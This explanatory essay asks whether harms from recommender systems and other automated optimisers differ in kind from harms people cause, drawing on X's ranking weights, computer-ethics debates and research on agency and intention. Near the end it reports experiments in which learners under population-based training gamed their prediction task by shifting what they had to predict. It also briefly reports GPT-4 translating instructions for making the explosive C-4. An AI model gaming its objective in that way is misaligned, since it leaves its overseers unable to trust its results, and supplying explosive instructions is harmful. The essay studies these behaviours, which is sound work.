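# How harm from automated optimisation differs from harm caused by people

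## How recommender systems work, and what they are compared with

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), choose the next video on YouTube, and pick the products that an online shop shows beside the one a customer is viewing. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a recommender often works without a query, whereas a search engine needs one and tailors its results much less to the person. A company that runs a recommender therefore has more freedom to choose what people see than one that runs a search engine.

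Suppose a propagandist makes up a story about a vaccine and pays to show it to a million readers. On another platform, a ranking system shows the same story to a million readers because its model predicts that they will reply to it. Both groups may end up equally misinformed. The propagandist wanted readers to believe the story, but there may have been nobody building or running the ranking system who wanted that, or even knew the story existed. To decide whether this is a different kind of harm or the familiar harm of bad publishing with more readers, we first need to know what a ranking system does when someone opens an app.

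### How the software assembles a feed

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way, and the similarities far outweigh the differences, according to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. X's feed is the easiest to follow because the company has published much of its code. X (2026) describes the stages of its "For You" feed in the documentation. In August 2026 the company added the numbers that its live system uses, which Antipov (2026) sets out in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

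A recommender system first gathers candidates, using a fast, crude program because a platform holds far too many posts to score each one for every visit. X draws on two pools: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, a model converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose lists most closely match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked author or containing a muted word. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps fifty after scoring and shows thirty-five. The extra fifteen are there to replace posts that later safety checks remove.

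For each candidate post, a model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. X's list runs from liking, replying and reposting to blocking the author and reporting the post. JOPR counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model extrapolates from how similar users responded to similar posts, not from a theory of what makes a post good. The results are poor for any one person. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the recommender shows them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. The essay attributes the systems' power to the accuracy of their predictions in aggregate.

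Sixty probabilities do not yet make an order. The software multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions the company welcomes have positive weights, while hiding, muting and reporting have negative ones. The software then sorts the posts by score, highest first.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the probabilities are higher than real ones tend to be. A like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and a hide (the user asks to see less of this) has a weight of −50.

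| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a hide | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25 |

Post B ranks first, although the model predicts half as many likes and twice as many hides for it as for post A. Its lead comes entirely from replies, and the score does not depend on what they say, so thanks and insults count the same. Post A would rank first if the reply weight were below 5, or if the company left that weight at 10 and made the penalty for a hide heavier than −150. If each post were shown to a million such users, B would get 20,000 more replies than A, and 1,000 more users would hide it because they would rather not have seen it. Whoever chose the weights decided how many replies make up for a hide, without considering either post.

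Once the feed is on the screen, the platform logs how the user responds to each post, including when they do nothing. This log affects later feeds in two ways. It extends the user's history, so the next visit starts from different inputs even if the model stays the same. It also joins the data engineers use to retrain the model. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos, according to an estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay. The log is an imperfect record of taste because people can respond only to what the ranker shows them, and they pay more attention to the top of a feed than to the bottom, a bias engineers have to correct for.

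This kind of system is a one-step ranker. It scores each item on the user's likely immediate response and does not plan ahead, which would require a different kind of training.

### What people set and what the model learns

Engineers used to write much more of the procedure by hand. In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with EdgeRank, a formula in which staff had specified how to measure a user's closeness to a poster, how much weight a photo got relative to plain text, and how quickly a post lost value with age. Machine learning replaced EdgeRank, and by 2018 Facebook was using a weighted sum of learned probabilities much like the one above.

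X claims to have gone further. In its May 2026 documentation, the company says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". It makes its predictions with a transformer, the neural network design behind current chatbots. X adapted this transformer from Grok-1, a large language model that xAI had released openly. The network takes in a user's sequence of past actions, where a chatbot would take in a sequence of words, and outputs the probabilities of the user's next actions.

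The claim is a fair description of the predictions but a poor one of the feed, because the weights are constants set by hand in a configuration file. In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying a link to send elsewhere 20, while "not interested" had −43.2 and a report −234. (The ratio of like to reply is the same as in the invented example, and if "not interested" stands in for a hide, post B still wins under X's weights, by about 0.089 to 0.057.) Other hand-set numbers adjust the score after the addition. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts by strangers lose a quarter of their score. One little-seen post from a small account can move up to about fifteenth place. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, so a friend's post moves up if the predicted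 chance of a reply is high and hardly moves otherwise.

According to an explanation X added to the code, the large negative weight for reports multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. On average, then, the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds. X added the explanation after users misread the weights soon after the release and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5).

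Companies change these numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 formula. In that version a reply counted for as much as 27 reposts, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*; by August 2026 it counted for five. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps after August and that a like now has a weight of 0.708. Mick is a single user who reviews each release with a chatbot's help, so the exact values deserve some caution, but one would expect frequent adjustment.

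The published code is also incomplete. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it says spammers would exploit them. A researcher quoted by Engadget describes a harder problem that publishing more code would not solve: more and more of the decision is made by neural networks that the company's own engineers do not understand.

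People still decide which user responses count and by how much, and they add corrections when they dislike the results. The model learns which posts produce those responses in which users. The feed can fill up with a certain kind of rumour because it attracts replies, even if nobody at the company has noticed that it does.

### Objective, proxy, optimiser, harm and risk

The weighted score is an example of an *objective*, the quantity that a system is built or trained to make as large (or as small) as possible. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps a healthy public debate, but it can't use these to judge whether a particular post should go to a particular person. Platforms therefore use clicks, replies and viewing time, which they can measure for each post within seconds. Such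 recorded activity is called *engagement*.

An *automated optimiser* is a machine process that searches among possible actions or settings for those that score best on an objective. A recommender contains two. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to find the best fit between its predictions and the logs. In use, the ranker searches the candidates for the highest scores. Either can be at fault, since a model may predict replies badly, or predict them very well when replies were the wrong objective.

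*Harm* here means a setback to something that a person or group has good reason to care about, such as health, money, safety or a true picture of events. Stray and colleagues similarly define values as what people consider important in life, and say that harms arise when a recommender does not operate in accordance with them. They add that avoiding harm cannot be the whole specification. An instruction not to promote false news leaves open which true stories to show, so a designer also has to choose a positive objective. *Risk* is the prospect of harm, so a feed can carry a serious risk for years without yet causing any. The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

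Recommenders are the most familiar automated optimisers, but there are others. In an online ad auction, software typically multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a click, then awards the slot to the advertiser with the highest expected revenue. Pricing software moves the price of a hotel room or a flat towards the level predicted to earn the most. A route planner gives each driver the route with the shortest predicted travel time. Trading programs buy and sell for profit within set limits, often faster than a person could read the order. Developers train chatbots on user ratings to produce more of the answers that people rate highly.

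### Tool, accident and mixture

Harm can reach people through an optimiser in three ways, and much confusion comes from using examples of one to argue about another.

A person may use the software as a tool. A fraudster who buys advertisements supplies the purpose, and the ad system finds the people most likely to click. Someone inside the company can also write a preference into the ranking code. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, says in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code openly revealed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner. He finds the newer code less transparent than it looks, now that a transformer controls the selection. A line of code that favours one author is evidence of somebody's intention, whereas a slant in a network's parameters might be there by design or by accident.

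An optimiser may also cause harm that nobody intended. For years, websites have carried advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay says the cause is almost certainly optimisation for clicks, not a malicious advertiser. So few people click on any advertisement that if one in a thousand clicks on a revolting one, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success. It does not count the people who leave the page in disgust, and the website loses their visit. This explanation is an inference, and the essay gives no measurements to support it.

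404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes a study in which researchers compared volunteers' answers to a questionnaire about their values with the posts they saw on X. Posts from accounts the volunteers followed reflected their stated values, but the content that the algorithm was more likely to amplify ran, overall, against those values. One would expect this pattern from a score that counts angry replies the same as any others, even if no one at X wanted users to be angry. The correlation does not show that the feed left anyone worse off, and some people may be glad to see opposing views.

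In other cases, people and the optimiser act together. The revolting advertisements also belong in this group, since advertisers noticed what the click rate rewarded and began to exploit it. The same essay reports that American politicians became less civil online after learning that uncivil posts drew more attention. That result depended on both the ranking, which gave uncivil posts more attention, and the politicians, who wrote more of them. Platforms sometimes respond by changing the objective. X now labels posts that fish for replies and says it does not count predicted replies towards their rank, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that the rule is in force.

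Most real cases are probably of this mixed sort. *Human-driven harm* is harm caused mainly by what people decide to do, and it covers negligence and self-interest as well as malice. A case can also change character over time. A company that sets a reply weight without knowing its effects has caused harm without seeking it. If its staff then find out that the weight favours enraging posts and keep it because the traffic is good, the software runs exactly as before, but people have now decided to keep it running that way.

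## What would make the difference one of kind

Anyone who says that automated harm differs in kind from harm caused by people first has to say which differences count. A propagandist and a ranking system that spread the same vaccine story differ in many ways, but some differences don't matter. A lie on the radio differs from a lie in a newspaper, for example, but few people would call it a new kind of lie.

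From roughly 1985 to the early 2000s, philosophers debated whether computers in general raise ethical issues that are different in kind. They never settled the question, partly because they had no agreed criterion. According to *Foundational issues in information ethics*, authors who call computer ethics unique mean different things by the word. One possible meaning is that some acts involving computers have a moral quality that no other act has. That would be hard to show, since philosophers take the usual terms, such as obligatory and permissible, to cover every act.

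### The quarrel over computer ethics

Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) traces the typical problem in computer ethics to a "policy vacuum", which arises when computers give people new options that existing rules cover badly or not at all. Often a concept is missing too. Before lawmakers could protect computer programs, they had to decide whether a program was more like a text, a process or an idea that nobody owns. Stealing office computers creates no such difficulty, because theft law already covers it. Moor thought computers were special because people can shape them to do anything that can be broken down into inputs, outputs and logical steps, not because they are cheap and plentiful, as pencils also are.

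Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, made the stronger claim that some moral problems would not exist without computers. To show this, he looked for the nearest case involving some other machine and asked whether our moral judgement carries over from it. In September 1989 a hospital computer system in Washington broke down because its count of days since the start of 1900 had passed 32,767, the largest number it could store. A car's odometer also runs out of digits, but the brakes keep working when it does, so Maner rejected the analogy. He had once thought that problems which computers merely aggravate deserved special status, but by 1996 he no longer did.

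His method is weak here because it accepts only machines as analogies, and the closest analogy to a recommender system is a newsroom. The results also depend on who applies it. Moor describes a programmer who diverted leftover fractions of a cent of bank interest to his own account, and calls it ordinary stealing. Maner imagines almost the same fraud, half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts, or $6,000 a year, and concludes that we seem to have invented a kind of stealing in which nobody loses anything of significant value.

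Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, took a middle position. She called the problems new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve something familiar, such as privacy or harm, but the technology changes what people can do by moving their bodies. Someone alone in a room can now disrupt thousands of lives by pressing keys. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, argued that none of Maner's cases was uncontroversially unique, and that Johnson's metaphor left open whether a new species differs from its ancestors a little or enormously.

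Herman Tavani, another philosopher in the debate, identified a bad inference behind much of it. According to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, his point is that a technology can have unique features and raise moral issues without any of those issues being unique. A ranker makes some sixty predictions about each of a few thousand posts while the user waits, which no newspaper ever did. But if a reader believes a false story as a result, that harm isn't new.

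### Four tests

It is easier to make progress with four narrower questions, each of which compares an automated harm with its nearest human-made relative.

An injury passes the *harm test* if it could not exist without automation. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in separating harms from wrongs, which are cases of unjust treatment. An earthquake, for example, can harm people without wronging them. This distinction lets us compare injuries before deciding whether anyone is to blame. The description of the injury has to name the interest that suffered, such as health or money, because an injury described as "believing a rumour that a neural network selected" would pass by definition. If a parent skips a child's vaccination because of a false story in a feed, the injury clearly fails the test, since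 a leaflet could have had the same effect. Clear passes are rare. If people have an interest in being judged by a human being, apart from their interest in a correct verdict, then a defendant sentenced by a program loses something that no human judge, however bad, could take away.

A harm passes the *cause test* if it can now arise with nobody wanting or foreseeing it, where it used to take somebody who did. The second half of that condition is needed because unforeseen accidents are old. Moor recalls that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that never produced independent faults at the same time, which is what they faced in the real accident. Perhaps no programmer consciously decided to leave that case out, but the author of a printed manual could have made the same omission. For a clear pass, take the ranker's vaccine rumour, supposing that nobody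 at the company knew of it. Matching stories to readers used to require somebody to read the stories. A reservation program whose owner has told it to list the owner's flights first is a clear fail. (Moor describes a real program, SABRE, with a built-in bias towards American Airlines. Braniff, a rival airline, sued, claiming that the bias had contributed to its financial difficulties.)

A harm passes the *distribution test* if losses cluster on the same people or at the same time, or if extreme losses become more likely (a heavier tail). A change in the average is not enough. In a hypothetical example, a hundred benefit offices serve 1,000 claimants each, and every year each office has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of adopting a faulty rule that wrongly cuts off everyone it serves. On average 1,000 people a year lose their benefits, and the chance that ten or more offices fail in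 the same year is below one in a million. If a single program with the same one-in-a-hundred chance of a faulty rule serves all the offices, the average is still 1,000 a year, but all 100,000 people lose their benefits in about one year in a hundred and nobody does in the other years. The harm from this program clearly passes the test. A program that scattered its mistakes as clerks do, but made twice as many, would clearly fail, even though it did more harm on average.

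A harm passes the *remedy test* if blame, deterrence and refusal stop working against it. Suppose the pricing programs of two hotels each learn from experience that prices stay high as long as neither cuts them. Guests overpay, just as they would if the managers had secretly agreed to fix prices. But no manager agreed to anything, so there is no conspirator to blame, a penalty for conspiring deters nobody, and no employee received an order he could have refused. This case clearly passes the remedy test, but it clearly fails the harm test because paying too much for a room is nothing new. If an owner orders engineers to promote a story he knows is false, the harm clearly fails the remedy test because all three remedies are still available.

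### Thousands of editors

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a newspaper changes both the content and who chooses it. The human-editors comparison is a thought experiment that keeps the content fixed. In it, a company switches off its ranker and hires thousands of editors, whom it pays by the click. The editors have the same records of each user's behaviour and produce exactly the same feed. No real company could do this. With two thousand candidate posts and sixty predictions for each, a single visit requires 120,000 estimates, which would take an editor more than thirty-three hours at one a second. The thought experiment assumes that the editors can work fast enough.

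Readers see the same posts as before, so the posts harm them in the same way, and we can ignore the harm test. But the cause may differ. An editor who sends out the vaccine rumour has read it, so even if she only wants clicks, she could notice that the story is false and that readers may act on it. When software chooses the story, perhaps nobody is in a position to notice either of these things.

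If the editors learn that the rumour is keeping children from being vaccinated and carry on because it makes money, the harm becomes human-driven, even though the feed is the same. The staff who knowingly kept a harmful reply weight caused the same kind of harm.

The company could also give the editors a script. One editor estimates the chance that someone will reply to a post and multiplies it by ten, another estimates the chance that someone will hide it and multiplies that by minus fifty, and a third adds up the results and sorts the posts. Nobody has the job of judging whether a story is true, and the company may divide the work so finely that nobody reads a whole post. These editors are running the ranking program by hand. The script, which the company could have written without owning a computer, has removed most of the difference in cause between people and software.

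Some differences remain even so:

| Who makes the feed | Has anyone read the story? | Can anyone refuse to pass it on? | Do the choosers differ from one another? | Can anyone explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors paid by the click | Yes | Yes, at a cost in pay | Yes | Yes |
| Editors who know of the harm | Yes, and they know its effects | Yes, so carrying on is a choice | Yes | Yes |
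| Editors who follow a script | Perhaps only in part | Yes, by breaking the script | A little | Mostly by pointing to the script |
| Ranking software | Not necessarily | Only staff who happen to notice | No, if one model serves everyone | Staff can explain the weights, but often not the predictions |

These differences are smaller than they look. Editors whose income depends on clicks lose money by refusing, and experiments would have to show how often people in that position do refuse. Variety among editors protects readers only if the editors can use their own judgement, since editors who follow a strict script all make the same mistakes. When questioned, an editor can make up a respectable reason, whereas engineers can rerun a program on the same inputs and see exactly how much the predicted replies added to the score, though they often cannot find out why the network predicted those replies.

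### Three failures under the tests

In the nearest real case, software replaced the people. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) describe it, along with two other failures, in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*. Drawing on a branch of criminology that studies mass harms whether or not anyone has committed a crime, they argue that algorithms "may not alter what harms arise" but do alter how harms come about, how far they spread and who suffers them. If so, automated harms should usually fail this report's harm test and often pass its cause and distribution tests.

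In October 2013 Michigan began reviewing unemployment benefit claims with a system called MiDAS, which replaced an old mainframe and 400 employees who had checked claims and investigated discrepancies. MiDAS refused claims at a 13% higher rate than the manual system had and found fraud twice as often, but an estimated 85% of its fraud findings were false. The state seized tax refunds and garnished wages, and some people lost their homes. Clerks can also falsely accuse people, as Malik and colleagues accept, so the injury fails the harm test. It more plausibly passes the distribution test, because a configuration mistake applied to every claimant at once.

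MiDAS is a doubtful case on the cause test. The system was part of a drive to cut the state's deficit, and claimants alleged in court that it was rigged to find fraud without enough evidence. If so, somebody may well have wanted more findings of fraud, or at least expected them. The budget drive also makes it hard to tell how much of the increase in findings came from the software and how much from a harsher policy. And MiDAS, as described, applied rules that people had written rather than searching for the actions that score best on an objective, so it is closer to the editors with a script than to a recommender.

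Malik and colleagues go too far when they say that this potential for harm "is not present in non-algorithmic systems". Michigan could have sent its 400 employees a bad rule and threatened to dismiss anyone who departed from it. Some would probably have objected or quietly made exceptions, and the rest would have worked through the claims more slowly. Malik and colleagues say elsewhere that what once took a great deal of institutional work now happens at the flick of a switch, which implies that it was already possible.

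Their second case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a major American share index fell 9% within twenty minutes and then recovered most of the loss. One large automated order traded a fixed share of the market every minute, whatever the price, and other programs reacted to the price changes within milliseconds. The causes are still disputed, and the lasting losses were limited. Apparently nobody wanted the crash, but the same is true of many panics among human traders. Maner discusses a fall in the Dow Jones index in September 1986 that many analysts thought computer trading had sped up but not started. The remedy test gives a clearer result, because no trader can step in within a millisecond. Refusal was therefore useless once the programs had started, and the market's designers added circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically.

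Cambridge Analytica, the remaining case, supports the thesis least. The consultancy obtained Facebook users' data without their explicit consent and used it to target voters with political advertisements, including in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It wanted to sway them, so the case clearly fails the cause test. Malik and colleagues use it to argue that algorithms blur the link between causes and harms. But nobody knows whether the advertisements worked, and one analyst they cite thought the method changed few votes, if any. If it changed none, the software hid no harm to the election, although the consultancy did misuse people's data.

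All three cases were already notorious when they were chosen, so they can show that automated harms sometimes take these forms, but not how often they do.

### Whether enough degree makes a kind

Making something easier and less expensive seems to be only a difference of degree. Johnson points out that a company without computers could have recorded every sale and filmed every movement its employees made, though with great trouble and expense. She therefore prefers to say that computers enhanced this possibility rather than created it. Moor's remark about pencils and Maner's change of mind about aggravated problems also suggest a difference of degree.

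But a large enough quantity can change the result of a test. Suppose an appeals office can hear 5,000 cases a year. If clerks falsely accuse 1,000 people a year, each of them can have a prompt hearing. If a program falsely accuses 20,000 a year and all of them appeal, the backlog grows by 15,000 every year. Each accusation is the same kind of injury as before, but for most of the accused an appeal is no longer a remedy. Malik and colleagues report that false accusations overwhelmed the resources for hearings in Michigan. Maner's half-cent theft is similar, because police usually learn of a theft when the victim complains, and hardly anybody complains about half a cent.

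Whether a difference is one of kind can depend on the budget. With four times as many hearing officers the backlog would disappear, and a difference that money can remove looks like one of degree. Some differences in kind therefore seem to hold only relative to the institutions a society has at the time, though they still matter to someone waiting for a hearing. Money helps less with the cause test. An editor who chooses ten stories a day can read all ten, but no company could afford enough staff to read everything a large platform shows. Past some volume, a rumour can spread without anyone foreseeing the harm because there is too much to read.

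## Whether a recommender pursues a goal

The vaccine rumour that the ranker promoted passed the cause test because nobody at the company wanted or foresaw the harm. But critics of social media often talk as if the software had goals, such as keeping people hooked or making them angry. If it literally does, the harm has something like an author, though not a human one.

This way of talking treats three different relations between a thing and its effects as one. A bottle cap keeps water in because its makers *selected* its shape for that effect, discarding shapes that leaked. The cap does not adjust if water starts to leak. A thermostat *steers* the temperature of a room by turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A person who lights a stove because she is cold *intends* to warm the room. How far these relations apply to a recommender depends on how the company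 trains it and chooses among versions.

### Two items and five visits

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item per visit for five visits. Item A averages 0.30 clicks every time. Item B averages 0.20 on the first visit, but it changes the user, who then averages 0.50 clicks per visit on items like it.

| | Visit 1 | Visits 2 to 5 | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show A every time | 0.30 | 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 | 1.50 |
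| Start with B | 0.20 | 4 × 0.50 = 2.00 | 2.20 |

A one-step ranker compares 0.30 with 0.20 and shows A. Showing A leaves the user unchanged, so the ranker makes the same comparison on the next visit and never shows B. A long-horizon recommender, which engineers train to maximise the total response over many future steps, compares five-visit totals of 1.50 and 2.20 and starts with B. Two visits are enough for B to lead, by 0.70 to 0.60. B also leads over five visits, by about 0.67 to 0.58, even if each visit counts for half as much as the one before.

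B has caused a *preference shift*, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. We can't tell from the click totals whether the shift is bad. B could be the first lesson of a language course, which is dull until the learner can follow a conversation, or it could be the first of many videos claiming that doctors lie.

Engineers usually build long-horizon recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its *policy* (its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed) to increase the total reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe long-term optimisation as a growing trend and mention work by YouTube and Meta.

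### Describing a system by its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we ask whether it helps to treat a system as if it had goals. Someone who takes this *intentional stance* assumes that the system has certain beliefs and aims, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to achieve those aims. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the view as the claim that an agent's behaviour "can be usefully understood as trying to optimise an objective".

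Treating a thermostat as pursuing a goal adds little, because a description of its switch predicts its behaviour just as well. The approach is more useful for a one-step ranker with millions of parameters. Assuming that the ranker seeks the next click correctly predicts that it will show A, while assuming that it is trying to change the user wrongly predicts B. For the long-horizon recommender, assuming that it seeks the most clicks in total correctly predicts B. But a successful prediction does not establish what happens inside the machine. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the same warning about its own use of the term "motivations" for AI, which it offers as a model of inputs and outputs, not as a claim about the mechanism.

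Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two ways of getting a result. A selection process can try any of its options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice has to be right. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has one path. The missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and every turn it makes changes which turns are still open to it. A thermostat controls without searching, so it isn't an automated optimiser in the sense used so far. A chess program does both, because it searches through possible moves to steer a single game.

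The one-step ranker performs selection. It treats each visit as if its earlier choices had no effect on it. They do have an effect, but the score doesn't account for it. The long-horizon recommender performs control, since it can't return the user to an earlier state and try a different option. Demski concedes that the distinction is informal and that some systems are best viewed both ways. He also points out that effective controllers very often come from a search, as animals came from evolution. A recommender may therefore steer its users without planning when they open the app, if its training has already found a policy that steers them.

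### Whether it would act differently

Under a sharper test from Kenton and colleagues, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their worked example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction from the one it chose. If it goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70, so a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. This suggests that it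 had been going right because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, though a trained policy with frozen parameters generally is not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

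Platforms keep retraining their recommenders, so it makes sense for the test to include retraining. Suppose users tire of item A and its clicks fall to 0.10. After retraining, the one-step ranker switches to B, so it passes the test for immediate clicks. Suppose instead that immediate clicks stay at their original values but seeing B no longer changes what users want later. After retraining, the one-step ranker still shows A, but the long-horizon recommender drops B, because showing B once and then A four times would yield 1.40 clicks, while showing A all five times would yield 1.50. Only the long-horizon recommender responds to how B affects users' later wants, so only it steers those wants.

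### What counts as intending

A recommender that steers towards an outcome may still not intend it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the reasons for a choice. Suppose an agent chooses one action over another. It intended an outcome of the chosen action if the other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about that outcome too.

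Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends the payout. If something else were certain to destroy the car, he would want the fire as much as ever, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. (Alice may not find the distinction comforting, and lawyers have a separate category, indirect intent, for side effects that are almost certain.)

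We can apply the same procedure to the long-horizon recommender. Suppose we guarantee that A would change the user exactly as B does. Starting with A then yields 0.30 + 4 × 0.50 = 2.30 clicks, more than the 2.20 from B, so there is no longer a reason to show B. By this definition, the recommender showed B in order to change the user. Now suppose B also ruins the user's sleep. If we guarantee only that A would ruin it too, A still yields 1.50 clicks, less than the 2.20 from B, so the bad sleep is a side effect.

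The result is different for the one-step ranker. Suppose A gradually makes the user more irritable. Even if B were guaranteed to do the same, it would get only 0.20 clicks now against 0.30 for A. The ranker would still choose A, so the irritability is not intended. The same is true of every lasting change this ranker causes, however large.

This definition requires the system to have a model of what its actions cause, which is hard to identify by inspecting a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and observes whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to get a user to say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

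The behavioural version also makes mistakes. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, this version implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him, because its behaviour changed when he said he already knew. It seems more likely that the extra sentence made the danger of the request more obvious. A thermostat would also pass if any change of output counted, because it stops heating when the room will be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that this version covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it most appropriate for those that already behave like competent maximisers.

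| | Does a goal help to predict it? | How does it get its result? | Would it act differently if its actions had other effects? | What does it intend, by the definition of Ward and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly | It steers without searching | No, though its designers would have | Nothing, unless any change of output counts |
| One-step ranker | Yes: the next click | It searches afresh at each visit | After retraining, if immediate clicks change | The next click |
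| Long-horizon recommender | Yes: total clicks | It steers the user across visits | After retraining, if later clicks change too | Clicks, and the preference shift that brings them |

### The objection that a recommender only predicts

Software that predicts clicks and sorts a list could still be pursuing a goal, since a chess program also chooses moves by predicting where they lead. The case against goal pursuit is stronger for one-step rankers, which predict only the immediate response to each item. If most recommenders are of that kind, worries about steering users apply to few real systems.

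As a safeguard, Tom Everitt and colleagues once proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The recommender would then seem to gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, later pointed out that the model is usually trained on past data, in which people may have clicked after the content had already changed their opinions. If a kind of post makes readers more partisan and partisan readers click more, the model learns that such posts get more clicks from such readers, even if it contains nothing about why. If people came to react differently to the posts, the data would change, and so would the recommendations. So by the test of Kenton and colleagues, the recommender influences opinion in a goal-directed way even though it uses only predictions.

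How much this matters depends on how far ahead the ranker predicts. A ranker that predicts the next click scores B at 0.20. If the company instead asks for predicted clicks over the following week, and a typical user visits five times a week, an accurate model would score B at 2.20 and A at 1.50. The software would then pick B, the item that changes the user, even though it still only predicts and sorts.

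A company can get the same result even if every ranker optimises only for the next click. For example, it might have two versions of such a ranker. The first predicts clicks correctly and shows A. The second, through some accident of training, wrongly predicts 0.35 clicks from B and so shows B, even though A would get more immediate clicks. The company gives each version to a million users and keeps whichever has the better retention (the share of users still active some time later). Over five visits, users of the accurate version click 1.5 million times and users of the mistaken version 2.2 million times. If people who click more are more likely to stay, the company will keep the mistaken version. Retraining may later correct the error, but any version that still makes it will then do better in the next test.

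The company's test compared 1.50 with 2.20 after the fact, much as evolution sorts animals by which of them survive, and no ranker made that comparison in advance. Redwood Research states the general principle that selection favours a pattern inside an AI system to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learning program would make its own task easier by changing what it had to predict. The program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was always zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict from then on. An ordinary learning algorithm ignored this opportunity. The paper calls such an incentive *hidden* from the learner, because the learner behaves as if the incentive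 were not there. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. With this loop, learners could fail the test badly, giving the wrong guess that made later guesses easier, although the measure of success had not changed.

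Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They built the simulation so that every version would change its users to some extent, but the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They tried to prevent this by rotating learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from changing a group. The rotation worked in the small tests but failed in the recommender simulation. These are toy models, and population-based training selects unusually strongly because it copies the learned parameters themselves, many times in one run. A company that compares a few versions a month would select more weakly.

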